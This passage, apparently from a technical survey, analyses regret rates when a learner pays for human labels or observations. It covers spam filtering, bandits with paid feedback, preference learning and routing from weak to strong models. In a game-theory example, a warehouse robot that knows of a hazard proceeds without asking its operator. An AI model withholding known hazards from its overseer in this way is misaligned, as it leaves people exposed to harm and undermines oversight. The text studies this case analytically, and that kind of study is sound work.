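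The regret rates now follow from the classification theorem. At c = 0, asking is optimal for every p, no two actions are neighbours, and a learner that always asks has zero regret. For c between 0 and 1/2, asking is a neighbour of each guess, and the learner can compare it with either guess by asking. The game is therefore locally observable, and regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. For c above 1/2, the learner has to compare the two guesses, but asking, the only informative action, is not optimal for any p. The game is then globally but not locally observable, and regret is of order T^(2/3).

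When c is exactly 1/2, the cell of asking shrinks to the single point p = 1/2, so asking is a degenerate action. The two guesses also tie at that point, so the definition of local observability lets the learner use asking, and the rate is still √T. This case requires the complete 2018 theorem.

### Why the exponent jumps at one half

When the loss from asking is small, a learner that can't yet tell which action is best gives up little by asking. Suppose the loss from asking is c = 0.3 and the probability of spam is p = 0.29. Guessing "not spam" is best, but asking adds only 0.01 to the expected loss per message. If p is 0.31, asking is the best action and adds nothing to regret. At c = 0.7, the expected loss from asking is always at least 0.2 higher than that of the better guess, however uncertain the learner is.

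The difference grows as p approaches the boundary between two cells. When p is a distance ε from a boundary, a learner needs about 1/ε² questions to find out which side p is on. The table gives the regret from those questions for p just below the lower boundary when c = 0.3 and just below the only boundary when c = 0.7.

| Distance ε | Questions needed | Regret at c = 0.3 | Regret at c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
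| 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 2,100 |
| 0.002 | 250,000 | 500 | 50,500 |

In the last row, the questions with the higher loss are no longer worth asking. The two guesses differ by 0.004 per message, so choosing the wrong one for a million messages adds a loss of 4,000, far less than the 50,500 lost in finding out which is better. The questions with the lower loss are still worth asking, since a wrong choice in that case adds 2,000 and finding out adds 500.

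For a fixed number of messages T, regret rises smoothly as the loss for asking, c, passes 1/2. The jump is in the exponent of T, so it appears only as T grows. When c is more than about 1/√T above 1/2, a short calculation, not a published theorem, gives worst-case regret of order (c − 1/2)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for independent outcomes, which exceeds √T in that range. Over a million messages, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is about 1,000 at c = 0.5, 2,200 at c = 0.51, 4,600 at c = 0.6 and 5,800 at c = 0.7. The change near c = 0 is also gradual, because always asking has regret of at most cT. At c = 0.0001, that regret is at most 100 over a million messages.

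### What this means for scarce human labels

One half is the expected loss of a blind guess between two equally likely labels. The learning rate therefore depends on whether a review costs less than the expected harm from a blind guess. If a wrong moderation decision does $5 of harm and a review costs $1, c = 0.2 and the game is easy. If the harm is only $1.50, c is about 0.67 and the game is hard.

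A learner with a low regret rate may still ask many questions. At c = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the best fixed action is to ask about every message, so a learner with almost no regret sends nearly all its messages to a person. In the dear game, the learner needs only about T^(2/3) questions, ignoring constants. That is 10,000 questions for a million messages (1%) and a million for a billion (0.1%). An organisation with expensive reviewers therefore learns more slowly, but the share of decisions it has to review falls towards zero as the number of messages grows.

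Two extensions follow from the same geometry, though both are short derivations, not published theorems. With more than two labels and a loss of 1 for any wrong guess, the threshold stays at 1/2. When two labels tie as the most likely, each has probability at most 1/2, so guessing either one has an expected loss of at least 1/2, and asking is at least as good if c ≤ 1/2. When c > 1/2, the environment can use only two of the labels, which reduces the problem to the two-label game.

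If the two errors carry different losses, a and b, the guesses tie at an expected loss of ab/(a + b), which becomes the threshold. For example, if a system must allow or block actions proposed by an AI agent, and allowing a harmful action carries a loss of 100 while blocking a harmless one carries a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.99. Raising the loss for the harmful action further barely changes the threshold, because the learner can always avoid that error by blocking. A review therefore falls below the threshold only if its loss is less than about that of one needless block, however severe the harm it could prevent.

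The analysis so far assumes a filter that sees no context. A filter that reads messages will be nearly certain about many of them. If it would misfile a message only 5% of the time, asking can be the best action only if the loss for asking is less than 0.05.

### Counting questions instead of pricing them

An overseer often has a fixed limit on the number of reviews instead of a penalty for each one. This version of the problem goes back to Helmbold and Panizza's *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (1997). They observed that programs can collect unlabelled documents and speech automatically, while correct labels require "expensive human expertise". Their learner has N prediction rules, called experts, one of which is always right. It receives every expert's prediction, makes its own, and then decides whether to ask for the label.

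A wrong prediction counts as a mistake only if the learner did not ask for the label, on the reasoning that a learner who asks can wait for the label before acting. Asking therefore replaces guessing, as in the spam-filter game. If wrong predictions also counted when the learner asked, the penalty for asking would be added to the penalty for a wrong action.

The learner can avoid all mistakes by asking whenever the rules not yet refuted disagree, but this can take N − 1 labels. Helmbold and Panizza prove that if a learner follows the majority of the surviving rules and asks for at most L labels on average, where L is no more than N/3, an adversary can force at least 2T/(9L) expected mistakes. The adversary divides the T rounds into 3L blocks. In each block a different rule predicts 1 while all the others predict 0, and the adversary secretly picks one of these 3L rules to be correct. The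 learner has at most a one-in-three chance of asking during the block where that rule predicts 1. If it doesn't, it follows the majority and is wrong for all T/(3L) rounds of the block.

A simple strategy comes within a factor of order log N of this bound. Whenever the surviving rules disagree, the learner asks with probability L/T. If it asks when the majority of the surviving rules is wrong, the answer eliminates at least half of them. This can happen at most log₂ N times, so the learner makes at most (T − L)(log₂ N)/L mistakes on average. With 4,096 rules, a million rounds and 1,000 labels, the two bounds are 222 and about 12,000 mistakes. Helmbold and Panizza improve the strategy slightly by asking more often when the surviving rules are evenly split.

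A short derivation again shows that if each label adds c to the loss, the best choice of L makes the total loss about 2√(cT log₂ N). Unlike in the spam-filter game, this is of order √T even when c is above 1/2. The difference arises because one of the rules is perfect, so a single label can permanently eliminate half the rules, whereas in the spam-filter game each label is only one draw from a distribution that the learner has to estimate.

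In *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) dropped the assumption of a perfect rule and measured regret against the best available one. They report matching upper and lower bounds on the excess error, and prove that average regret can vanish when the number of questions grows only slightly faster than log T. As in a hard game, n well-spread questions leave an error of about 1/√n in the estimated loss differences. An average regret of 0.01 therefore takes about 10,000 labels, whether the system makes a million decisions or a billion. The number of labels needed depends mainly on the accuracy wanted and much less on the number of decisions, provided the learner can spread its questions over the whole period.

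A learner can ask for even fewer labels when one rule is clearly better than the rest. Castro, Hellström and van Erven, in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, designed algorithms that need only about √T labels in that case. The algorithms still achieve optimal regret in the worst case, where the number of labels they collect is proportional to T.

### An expert who is always right

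A support system that receives a stream of customer questions faces the spam-filter game with many labels and context. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* models each question as an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents its meaning, drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The system either guesses which of N stored answers fits and gets no feedback, or asks an expert, who always gives the right answer. The expert's answers follow a fixed map that divides the space of embeddings into N convex regions, meaning that each region contains the straight line between any two of its points.

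For each answer, the learner's basic algorithm, the Conservative Hull-based Classifier, keeps the convex hull of the questions known to have that answer, which is the smallest convex region containing them. If a new question falls inside a hull, the learner gives that hull's answer, which convexity guarantees is right, and otherwise it asks.

With one-dimensional embeddings, each region is an interval and each hull is the segment between the smallest and largest known points. After n questions from an interval, the next one falls outside the hull only if it is the new smallest or largest, which has probability 2/(n + 1). Summing these probabilities gives about 2 log T questions to the expert per label, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate. In d dimensions, the bound is of order log^d T.

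These rates are far below √T because the assumptions are stronger than those of the classification theorem. The expert never errs and never changes the map, and a few labels can settle a whole region permanently. Questions must also arrive at random. An adversary could place each new question in the middle of the gap between two known regions, as in a binary search. The learner would then have to either ask the expert almost every time or guess with a constant chance of error, and either way regret would be proportional to T.

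The guarantee also helps little with real embeddings, because a hull covers much of its region only when the number of questions is exponential in d. In a simulation with 50 dimensions and 5,000 questions, the conservative algorithm asked about almost all of them. The paper therefore tests a less cautious version that guesses when the nearest hull is sufficiently closer than the second nearest, with an adjustable threshold. This version has no regret bound, but in 50 dimensions its regret was 23 when the questions formed tight clusters, compared with 10,000 for always asking. When the questions were spread uniformly, its regret was 9,559.

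The test on real data used 7,365 Quora questions in 1,103 groups, with a single answer that could serve each group. The system started with one example per group and handled the remaining 6,262 questions. A right guess earned 1 point, asking the expert lost 1 and a wrong guess lost 10. Asking therefore scored 2 points less than a right guess, and a wrong guess scored 11 less, which corresponds to c of about 0.18 (2/11). The paper measures regret against an oracle that always knows the answer without asking, so even a sensible question adds to regret.

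| Method, with the largest embedding model | Regret |
|---|---|
| Always ask | 12,524 |
| Always guess the nearest cluster centre | 2,442 |
| Bolder hull method, threshold 0.80 | 1,476 |
| Bolder hull method, threshold 0.90 | 836 |
| Bolder hull method, threshold 0.95 | 1,204 |
| Bolder hull method, threshold 1 (never ask) | 4,048 |

A regret of 836 is equivalent to 418 questions to the expert or 76 errors, out of 6,262 cases. However, the experimenters found the threshold of 0.90 by comparing results after the fact, which a deployed system can't do. The best threshold also varied with the data. It was 0.8 for a set of questions from the WikiAnswers forum and 0.3 for technical forums with only 1.34 questions per group. Where questions rarely repeat, the system has to ask the expert much more often.

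### Consulting an expert without adopting the answer

In all these models, a learner that asks also adopts the answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* separates asking from adopting. The learner predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and has its own forecast h. It can use h for free, or pay a fee for an expert's answer M and then adjust M by an amount that depends on how far M is from h. The learner has to fix the formula for this adjustment before it sees M.

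A small example from the paper shows how much this can help. The true value is 0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, and the learner's own forecast is 0, so its squared error is always 0.09. The expert's answer is too high by 0.2 + 0.1x, where x is a publicly known quantity between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the expert's squared error is also 0.09, so a learner that had to use the answer unchanged would gain nothing by asking. Subtracting 0.3 from the answer, however, makes it exactly right.

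The learner doesn't know the right correction at first, so an expert's early answers look bad. If the learner stops buying that expert's answers, it gets no more data to improve the correction. The total error from unfinished corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of purchases. The paper's algorithm bounds this error and allows for it when estimating what an expert could be worth. Its regret is of order √T log T against an oracle that knows all the probabilities and chooses the best expert and correction before seeing the answer.

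This guarantee allows the expert to be wrong in every round, provided the learner can learn to correct the errors. The errors must stay within known limits, and one fixed formula must give the best correction in every context. Asking the expert must also leave the outcome unchanged. The guarantee therefore covers a reviewer who is consistently too strict, but not one who grows careless or adapts to the system. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, by contrast, the learner can rely on every answer without correcting it.

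The experiments compared the algorithm with seven methods that use purchased answers unchanged. It had the lowest total of squared error and fees on one synthetic series and three temperature series. It beat the best alternative by about 7% on weather data from Jena, Germany, and 2% on data from Delhi. At the standard fees it bought an answer in every scored round of both series, so these gains came from correcting answers and choosing among experts, not from asking selectively. When the experimenters raised the Jena fee from its base level to fifty times that level, the share of rounds with a purchase fell from 96% to 0.1%. At the highest fee the algorithm's advantage almost disappeared, with a total of 4.174 against 4.182. The experts were other forecasting models and simulated sensors, so the results don't show whether human errors are regular enough to correct in this way.

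The learner in this model also sees the true outcome after every round, whether or not it asked the expert, and this is how it learns the expert's bias. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the learner sees only whether the action it chose was correct, and the guarantee for fallible experts is of order T^(2/3), or √T under an extra condition. In the spam-filter game, the person's answers are the only evidence. If a recipient calls every newsletter spam, including those they would want to keep, the filter receives the same answers as it would if all the newsletters were spam, so it can't learn to correct for the mistake, however often it asks.

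## Paying to see the reward of an action already taken

The spam filter can use a person's answer in place of its own guess, but many systems have to act before anyone can answer. A platform that moderates short-lived messages must allow or block each one immediately, and a chatbot must reply in real time, as Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues point out in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023). A person can assess these decisions only afterwards, so the cost of the assessment is added to any harm the decision did.

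Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model of this situation. In each round an agent chooses one of K actions, or arms, and receives a reward, but it sees that reward only if it also pays a fee c. Let μ* be the average reward of the best arm and r_t the reward in round t, and let q_t be 1 if the agent pays in that round and 0 otherwise. The regret is the expected value of

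R_T = Σ_t (μ* − r_t + c·q_t)

The benchmark is an agent that always plays the best arm and never pays, so every payment adds c to regret.

### The game with two arms

A small example, derived here rather than taken from a published theorem, shows where the model falls in the classification. In every round, arms A and B each succeed (loss 0) or fail (loss 1), and the outcome specifies the result each arm would give if chosen.

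| Action | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, silently | 0, sees nothing | 0, sees nothing | 1, sees nothing | 1, sees nothing |
| B, silently | 0, sees nothing | 1, sees nothing | 0, sees nothing | 1, sees nothing |
| A, and ask | c, sees success | c, sees success | 1 + c, sees failure | 1 + c, sees failure |
| B, and ask | c, sees success | 1 + c, sees failure | c, sees success | 1 + c, sees failure |

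Taking an action and asking to see its reward always loses exactly c more than taking the same action silently. For any c above zero, both asking actions are therefore dominated, and the two silent actions are neighbours. Their cells meet where "only A succeeds" and "only B succeeds" are equally likely.

The game is globally observable. One witness function assigns 1 to a failure after "A, and ask", −1 to a failure after "B, and ask", and 0 to everything else. When c > 0, the game is not locally observable, because no asking action is optimal under any distribution and the silent actions give no feedback. The game is therefore hard, with regret of order T^(2/3), and Krueger and colleagues place their model in the same class. At c = 0, asking is optimal wherever acting silently is, so the learner can use the asking actions to compare A and B. The game is then an ordinary bandit with regret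 of order √T.

In this game, the switch from easy to hard comes at c = 0, not at c = 1/2 as in the spam-filter game, because a learner that asks also incurs the loss of the action it took.

### How regret grows with the fee

As in the spam-filter game, the class changes abruptly but regret rises gradually with the fee. The trade-off is the usual one for hard games, and here the cost of exploring is the fee. If the learner pays in n rounds and then commits to the arm that looks better, the fees total cn and the remaining errors add about T/√n to regret, ignoring constants. These two terms are equal at n = (T/c)^(2/3), where each is c^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

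For c = 0.01 and a million rounds, this gives regret near 2,150, with payments in about 21% of rounds. The formula stops applying when c falls below T^(−1/2), which is 0.001 here, because it would require paying in more than T rounds. Below that point, the learner can pay in every round. The fees then total less than √T, so regret stays on the same order as in an ordinary bandit.

| Fee c | Share of rounds with a payment | Regret over 1,000,000 rounds |
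|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 21% | 2,150 |
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 4,640 |
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |

Tucker and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Their proof uses arms that are identical except for one, which is better by order (c/T)^(1/3). With a gap of that size, the payments needed to find the better arm are about as large as the reward lost by missing it.

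They also showed how to reach this rate with almost any standard bandit algorithm. If the algorithm's regret after n rounds is at most B√n, the learner buys the first (BT/2c)^(2/3) observations and then continues without paying. The method works only if the algorithm's average regret does not rise once the observations stop.

Fees can differ between actions. Checking a legal argument or a piece of code may need an expert, and so carry a higher fee than checking a short factual answer. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, proved that when actions are unrelated, the sum of the actions' fees replaces c, up to logarithmic factors. When similar actions have similar rewards, their algorithm can estimate the reward of a high-fee action by observing similar actions with lower fees. In one simulation built to have this structure, raising the highest fee hardly changed the algorithm's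 regret but increased the regret of the methods from Tucker and colleagues.

*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) earlier studied a related model with arbitrary reward sequences. In that model, the learner can also pay to see the rewards of arms it did not play.

### Why the value of a question is hard to compute

Without context, a learner that doesn't pay learns nothing. In the next round it faces the same choice with less time to use what it would learn, so if paying was not worthwhile before, it is not worthwhile now. The best plan is therefore to pay for a while and then stop permanently. Schur and colleagues proved that every strategy has a counterpart of this form with no higher expected regret in any instance of the game. The proof moves all the paid rounds to the front, which is harmless only if the reward distributions never change.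 The model therefore doesn't cover an overseer who keeps checking because they expect the system or its users to drift.

It is hard to decide when to stop paying to see rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1, dynamic programming gives the exact answer by working backwards from the last round. However, with K arms and T rounds, the number of possible states of knowledge grows as T^(2K), which is 10^16 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

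Common shortcuts fail. Optimistic algorithms act as if uncertain rewards were as high as the evidence allows, and Thompson sampling acts on one plausible hypothesis drawn at random. An agent that treats a single hypothesis as true has no reason to pay for an observation, so neither method ever does. Valuing observations one at a time also fails. If A has succeeded in six of ten trials and B in four of ten, no single further result can reverse their order, so one observation looks worthless even though fifty might be worth buying.

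Krueger and colleagues proposed the mind-changing cost heuristic as a substitute. The agent estimates m, the number of consecutive observations it would take to make the second-best arm look as good as the best one. It pays to observe a reward only if the cost of those observations, cm, is less than α times the regret it expects from committing now, where α is an adjustable constant.

Tests of the heuristic ran for 10,000 rounds, with fees of 2 and 50 for seeing a reward, although no reward exceeded 1. The heuristic never quite beat the best of the other methods, but its performance varied less with the fee. In a game with a fee of 2 and six arms, one with a success rate of 0.7, one with 0.5 and four with 0.4, it had slightly lower average regret than a rule with a preset stopping time and was much less sensitive to its parameter setting.

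Tucker and colleagues later compared this heuristic with a rule that buys an observation if doing so lowers an upper bound on future regret by more than the fee c. With two arms and a fee of 1, the older heuristic stopped sooner and chose the wrong arm more often. Stopping sooner helped when the arms were nearly equal or the game was short, and hurt otherwise. The newer rule can also use context to buy observations only where they are informative. On data from Yahoo's front page, it performed as well as a linear model that had learned from all the data for free.

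*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) instead estimated the value of paying by simulating possible futures. It tested this method on two arms with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, a fee of 0.5 and games of up to 40 rounds. With 200,000 simulations, the method was close to optimal in games longer than 15 rounds. In a game of 15 rounds, it wrongly ranked not paying above paying, even with 100,000 simulations. Paying early is worthwhile only if the agent uses the observed reward well in almost every later round, and in most simulated futures it doesn't.

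### Choosing which states to ask about

In a Markov decision process, each action also affects the state that the agent faces next. The agent can therefore also save on fees by not paying to see the reward of a state it can't avoid, because that reward doesn't affect which action is best. For example, every game of chess passes through the opening position, so a player gains nothing by learning the reward for reaching it.

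Krueger and colleagues compared two approaches over 4,096 episodes, with fees of 1 and 10. The first uses simulation to choose a number N and pays for the first N visits to every state. The second chooses a separate number for each state s and action a:

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c

Here E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the expected gain per episode from knowing that reward exactly, and k is an adjustable constant. On a track of ten states where only the last two were worth asking about, the second approach did better. On a chain of ten states with a reward at the end, it collected more reward but paid so many fees that the first approach did better overall. With the higher fee, never paying also did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues caution that these tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

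Schulze and Evans found that careful planning has a similar limit. On 25 random problems with five states, their simulation method earned an average of 60.2, against 55.7 for the simple rule of paying on the first N visits. On one of their largest problems, with 50 episodes of five steps, the simple rule earned 42.9 and the simulation method 32.9, because the same number of simulations had to cover far more possible futures.

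### Replacing an action or adding to it

The same reviewer at the same price can produce either kind of game, depending on whether the review comes before or after the decision. In the earlier moderation example, a review costs a fifth of the harm from a wrong decision (c = 0.2). Omitting constants, regret over a million posts is about 1,000 if the platform holds each uncertain post until a reviewer has decided, so that the review replaces the guess. It is about 5,850 if the platform decides at once and has some posts reviewed afterwards.

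The second design also has a worse benchmark. Its best fixed action loses 0.5 per post when half of the posts break the rules and the system can't tell which, whereas reviewing every post before deciding loses 0.2. But the second design needs reviews for only about 3% of posts, while the first would send nearly all of them to a person.

A support system that passes a customer to a human agent, or a coding agent that waits for approval before it runs a command, asks a human instead of acting, so the spam-filter game is the better model for these cases. When people rate replies that a chatbot has already sent, audit past decisions or assess patients in a medical trial, they give feedback in addition to the action, which has already been taken. Schulze and Evans give the example of a trial in which the treatments are cheap but a doctor's assessment costs £5,000 per patient. The patient has already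 had the treatment, so the assessment can help only later patients.

Companies that use language models to score customer comments or predict survey answers also add human labels to outputs they already have. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) studied how to divide a fixed labelling budget among many such tasks when nobody knows in advance where the model is unreliable. Their method learns where the model is unreliable as the labels come in. In a survey with 68 questions, it matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 4.5% fewer labels, and in synthetic tests with up to 22.7% fewer. The regret rates don't apply here because the method is meant to estimate averages accurately, not to choose actions.

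### Learning the environment and the person together

In the fee game, one paid observation reveals how good an action was. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, split this knowledge in two, so that the agent has to learn both what its actions do and what the person wants. They call the result a bandit alignment problem. In their main example, arm a produces result 1 with an unknown probability φ_a and otherwise result 0. The person's liking for result 1 from that arm is an unknown number θ_a between 0 and 1. The arm's expected reward is

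φ_a · θ_a + (1 − φ_a)(1 − θ_a)

An arm that produces result 1 in 90% of rounds is worth 0.74 to someone with θ_a = 0.8, but only 0.26 to someone with θ_a = 0.2. In each round, the agent either plays an arm and sees the result, or instead asks the person about one arm and receives a reward of −1. It never sees the reward of an arm. The reward for asking is so low that asking is never the best action, as in the spam-filter game with c above 1/2.

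Jeon and Van Roy prove that several natural strategies have regret proportional to T. An agent that asks at least once in every thousand rounds forever loses at least T/1000, because the person's preferences never change, so the later questions are wasted. Thompson sampling never asks and keeps choosing arms at random. An agent that gathers information for a fixed number of rounds τ and then stops also fails, because there is always some chance that τ rounds were too few to find the best arm. Jeon and Van Roy liken this to the current practice of adjusting a model to human preferences only before release.

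This seems to conflict with the proof by Schur and colleagues that stopping for good loses nothing, but the two results differ in what the stopping point may depend on. In the fee game, it can depend on T and on the observations so far, while Jeon and Van Roy keep τ fixed as T grows. If τ grows as T^(2/3), the calculation from the fee game gives sublinear regret here too, of order T^(2/3) up to logarithms for a fixed number of arms. This bound comes from a short derivation, not a published theorem. The objection therefore applies to a training phase whose length does not depend on how long the system will be in use.

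Jeon and Van Roy favour information-directed sampling, the method that Kirschner and colleagues used for linear games. They bound its regret by √(33 ln 4T) · (NT)^(3/4), where N counts both arms and questions. For 16 arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 9.5 million. No agent's regret can exceed 2 million in that time, so the bound is informative only over much longer periods. In simulations with 16 arms, the method's regret, averaged over ten random problems, grew roughly as √T. The regret of agents that explored for 3,200 or 16,000 rounds kept growing at a constant rate.

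They conjecture that √T is the true rate. This would be compatible with the worst-case T^(2/3) rate of hard games, because they average regret over randomly drawn problems. After n questions, an agent confuses two arms only if their values differ by less than about 1/√n, and in a random problem the probability of such a near tie is also about 1/√n. By this rough calculation, mistakes add about T/n to the regret, instead of the worst-case T/√n, so about √T questions are enough for regret of order √T.

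### When the person may decline to oversee

In the models so far, the person answers whenever the agent asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) makes the person a second player. An AI proposes an action, then either carries it out or asks. At the same time, the person decides whether to trust the proposal or oversee it if asked. The person can stop the action only if the AI asks and the person oversees. Asking and overseeing each have a cost, and both players receive the same reward. The person knows how much each result is worth to them, and the AI knows whether the proposal is safe.

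This is not strictly a partial monitoring game, because what the AI learns from a question depends on the person's strategy, and no fixed matrix Φ can describe such feedback. Tong therefore compares expected rewards and does not prove a regret rate.

The sharpest results assume that the proposal is either safe or hazardous and that there are two types of person. One type gains from a safe proposal and is harmed by a hazardous one, while the other is never harmed. The results also assume that the proposal's safety and the person's type are hidden and independent, that the person can only accept or reject the proposal, and that asking costs less than the harm it could prevent minus the cost of overseeing.

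Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. To the operator, a safe retrieval is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840. The operator puts the probability of a hazard at 0.3. The retrieval is then worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average, so the operator would trust the robot even if it asked. The robot's sensors have detected a failing shelf bracket, but it goes ahead without asking, because asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not make the operator step in.

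If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, asking would reveal the danger and the operator would stop the retrieval. The robot doesn't know which type of person it is working with. Under this protocol, it should ask about a hazard whenever the probability b that the person is the type that can be harmed exceeds 100/840, or about 0.12. At b = 0.5, the protocol gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per round over never asking.

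The threshold of 0.12 doesn't depend on the operator's estimate of the probability of a hazard. But an operator who ignores the meaning of the ask oversees only if that estimate exceeds 430/1270, or about 0.34. Whenever b is above 0.12 and the estimate is at or below 0.34, the robot lets a harm happen that both sides would have given up some reward to avoid. Reducing the penalty for asking does not help in this region, because the operator would still not act on the questions.

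Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from accidents. A hazardous retrieval topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time and a safe one never does, so the operator needs only 1.1 hazardous retrievals on average to identify the hazard. When the evidence is subtler, the operator needs at least L/η rounds on average, where L is the gap in log-odds between the operator's estimate and the threshold, and η is the average shift in log-odds per round. In the example, L is about 0.18, so if η were 0.01, the operator would need at least 18 harmful rounds on average.

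The robot can shorten this by asking in every round in which it knows of a hazard, even though the operator ignores the first request and responds only from the next round. Tong proves that asking in this way is better than never asking if b exceeds 0.12/γ, where γ is the weight of next round's reward relative to this round's. At γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.13. The best policy over many rounds is still an open problem, and so is the case in which actions change the state of the world. The model also doesn't cover an AI that would gain by not disclosing a hazard, because the players share one reward.

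## Errors that surface only when the system defers

The warehouse operator can see when a retrieval goes wrong, but many deployed systems make errors that go undetected unless the system hands the case to something more reliable. When a support bot gives a customer a wrong answer, the customer may leave, and the logs look the same as they would after a right answer. When the bot passes the question to a human agent, the agent's answer shows whether the bot's own would have been right.

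*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) named this kind of feedback after a learner that judges apples by appearance and finds out whether an apple is good only by accepting it. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives card fraud as an example. A company that investigates a transaction learns whether it was fraudulent, but investigations cost money, and a transaction it lets through gives it no immediate information. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) mentions predictions of reoffending. If a court refuses to release someone because of such a prediction, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

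Because only one of the two decisions reveals the truth, Long and colleagues count the two kinds of error separately. Suppose a learner that always saw the truth would make at most M₊ mistaken acceptances and M₋ mistaken rejections. They convert it into an apple-tasting learner whose expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

The square root comes from balancing two kinds of mistake. The learner can't see its mistaken rejections, so it accepts a random fraction ε of the items it would otherwise reject. Over T items, this adds at most εT mistaken acceptances. A learner that always saw the truth would make at most M₋ mistaken rejections, but this one makes each of them about 1/ε times before it catches one and corrects its rule, for a total of about M₋/ε. With M₋ = 10 and a million items, the sum εT + M₋/ε is smallest when ε is about 0.3%, and it is then about 6,300.

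### Serving a weak answer or paying for a strong one

Companies that run language models can save money by using a small model for easy questions and a large one for hard questions. Balagopalan and colleagues treat this choice, known as routing, as an apple-tasting game. A weak model drafts an answer at negligible cost. The system either serves that answer or defers, which means that it pays 1 to query a strong model and serves the strong answer instead. Serving a wrong weak answer costs ℓ, which is more than 1. The game assumes that the strong model is always right, so the hidden outcome is whether the two models agree. With p as the probability that they disagree, the game for ℓ = 2.5 is:

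| Action | Models agree | Models disagree | Expected loss | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the weak answer | loss 0, sees nothing | loss 2.5, sees nothing | 2.5p | p from 0 to 0.4 |
| Defer | loss 1, sees "agree" | loss 1, sees "disagree" | 1 | p from 0.4 to 1 |

The system should defer when the probability p of an error exceeds 0.4, or 1/ℓ in general. The cells for serving and deferring share a boundary at that point, so the two actions are neighbours. The witness function for the loss of serving minus the loss of deferring assigns −1 to "agree", 1.5 to "disagree" and 0 to serving. Its average over many deferrals is 1.5p − (1 − p) = 2.5p − 1, which is positive exactly when deferring is better. The function uses feedback only from deferring, one of the two neighbours, so the game is locally observable and therefore easy, with regret of order √T.

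Dividing the losses by 2.5 turns these rows into "guess not spam" and "don't know" from the spam-filter game at c = 0.4. The spam-filter game becomes hard when c exceeds 1/2, but the routing game is easy for every ℓ above 1. At ℓ = 1.8, for example, the loss from deferring is 0.56 times the loss from an error. Deferring is still the best action when p is above 0.56 because the routing game has no opposite guess to choose instead. When ℓ is 1 or less, serving is optimal for every p, so the game is trivial.

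### A system that never defers

If the system never defers, its record shows no errors, whether the weak model is wrong on 5% of questions or on 90%. At 5%, serving every answer is the best fixed action. At 90%, serving loses 2.5 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.25 more per question than deferring, so regret grows in proportion to T.

Removing the option to defer from L would reduce regret to zero without improving any answers, because the only action left for comparison would be the one the system already takes.

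A system that defers only when its current estimate favours deferring can get stuck in the same way. Suppose p is 0.6, and the system defers on its first question. With probability 0.4 the models agree, and the estimate of p falls to zero. The system then serves every later answer and receives no evidence that could correct the estimate. It loses 0.5 more per question than it would by deferring. Its expected regret is therefore at least about 0.2 per question. Too high an estimate does much less damage, because the system keeps deferring and new comparisons bring the estimate down.

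Deferring at random some of the time prevents this. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study a battery-powered device that can classify an input itself or send it to an accurate model on a server. They compare the device with the rule, from a given list, that would have made no mistakes while calling the server least often. Their algorithm keeps every rule it has not yet seen make an error. It follows the remaining rules when they agree. When they disagree, it calls the server with probability ε and otherwise gives one of the answers they propose.

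Each bad rule makes about 1/ε mistakes before the device catches it, while random calls add at most εT to the total number of calls. Over a million inputs, ignoring logarithms and the number of rules, ε = 0.1% gives about 1,000 extra calls and 1,000 mistakes, while ε = 1% gives about 10,000 extra calls and 100 mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve the exponents in this trade-off. They also note that the general theory would suggest a T^(2/3) rate for their game. They can keep both extra calls and mistakes to about √T because their benchmark never makes a mistake, so one observed error is enough to discard a rule for good.

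### Which patterns of error a system can learn

The routing game treats all questions alike. At the other extreme, the weak model's errors may follow an exact rule that the learner doesn't know, such as failing on every question about one topic. Raman and colleagues determine how many mistakes a learner must make when the true rule belongs to a known class. In routing, a mistake is either serving a wrong answer or deferring needlessly, and a justified deferral does not count as a mistake.

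The expected number of mistakes provably stays constant, grows as √T or grows as T. With full information, only the constant and linear rates are possible. If the weak model is right on exactly one kind of question out of infinitely many, the learner can defer on everything until it sees the models agree, and it then knows the whole rule after a single mistake. If the weak model is instead wrong on exactly one kind, a learner that serves all of the weak model's answers never finds out which kind that is.

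A short argument gives the √T rate for the second example. Over a million rounds, an adversary can present 1,000 kinds of question, each 1,000 times in a row. A learner that tests every kind makes about 1,000 needless deferrals. If it skips one kind, the adversary can make the weak model fail on that kind, and the learner then serves 1,000 wrong answers. This makes a rare, isolated failure harder to learn about than a rare success.

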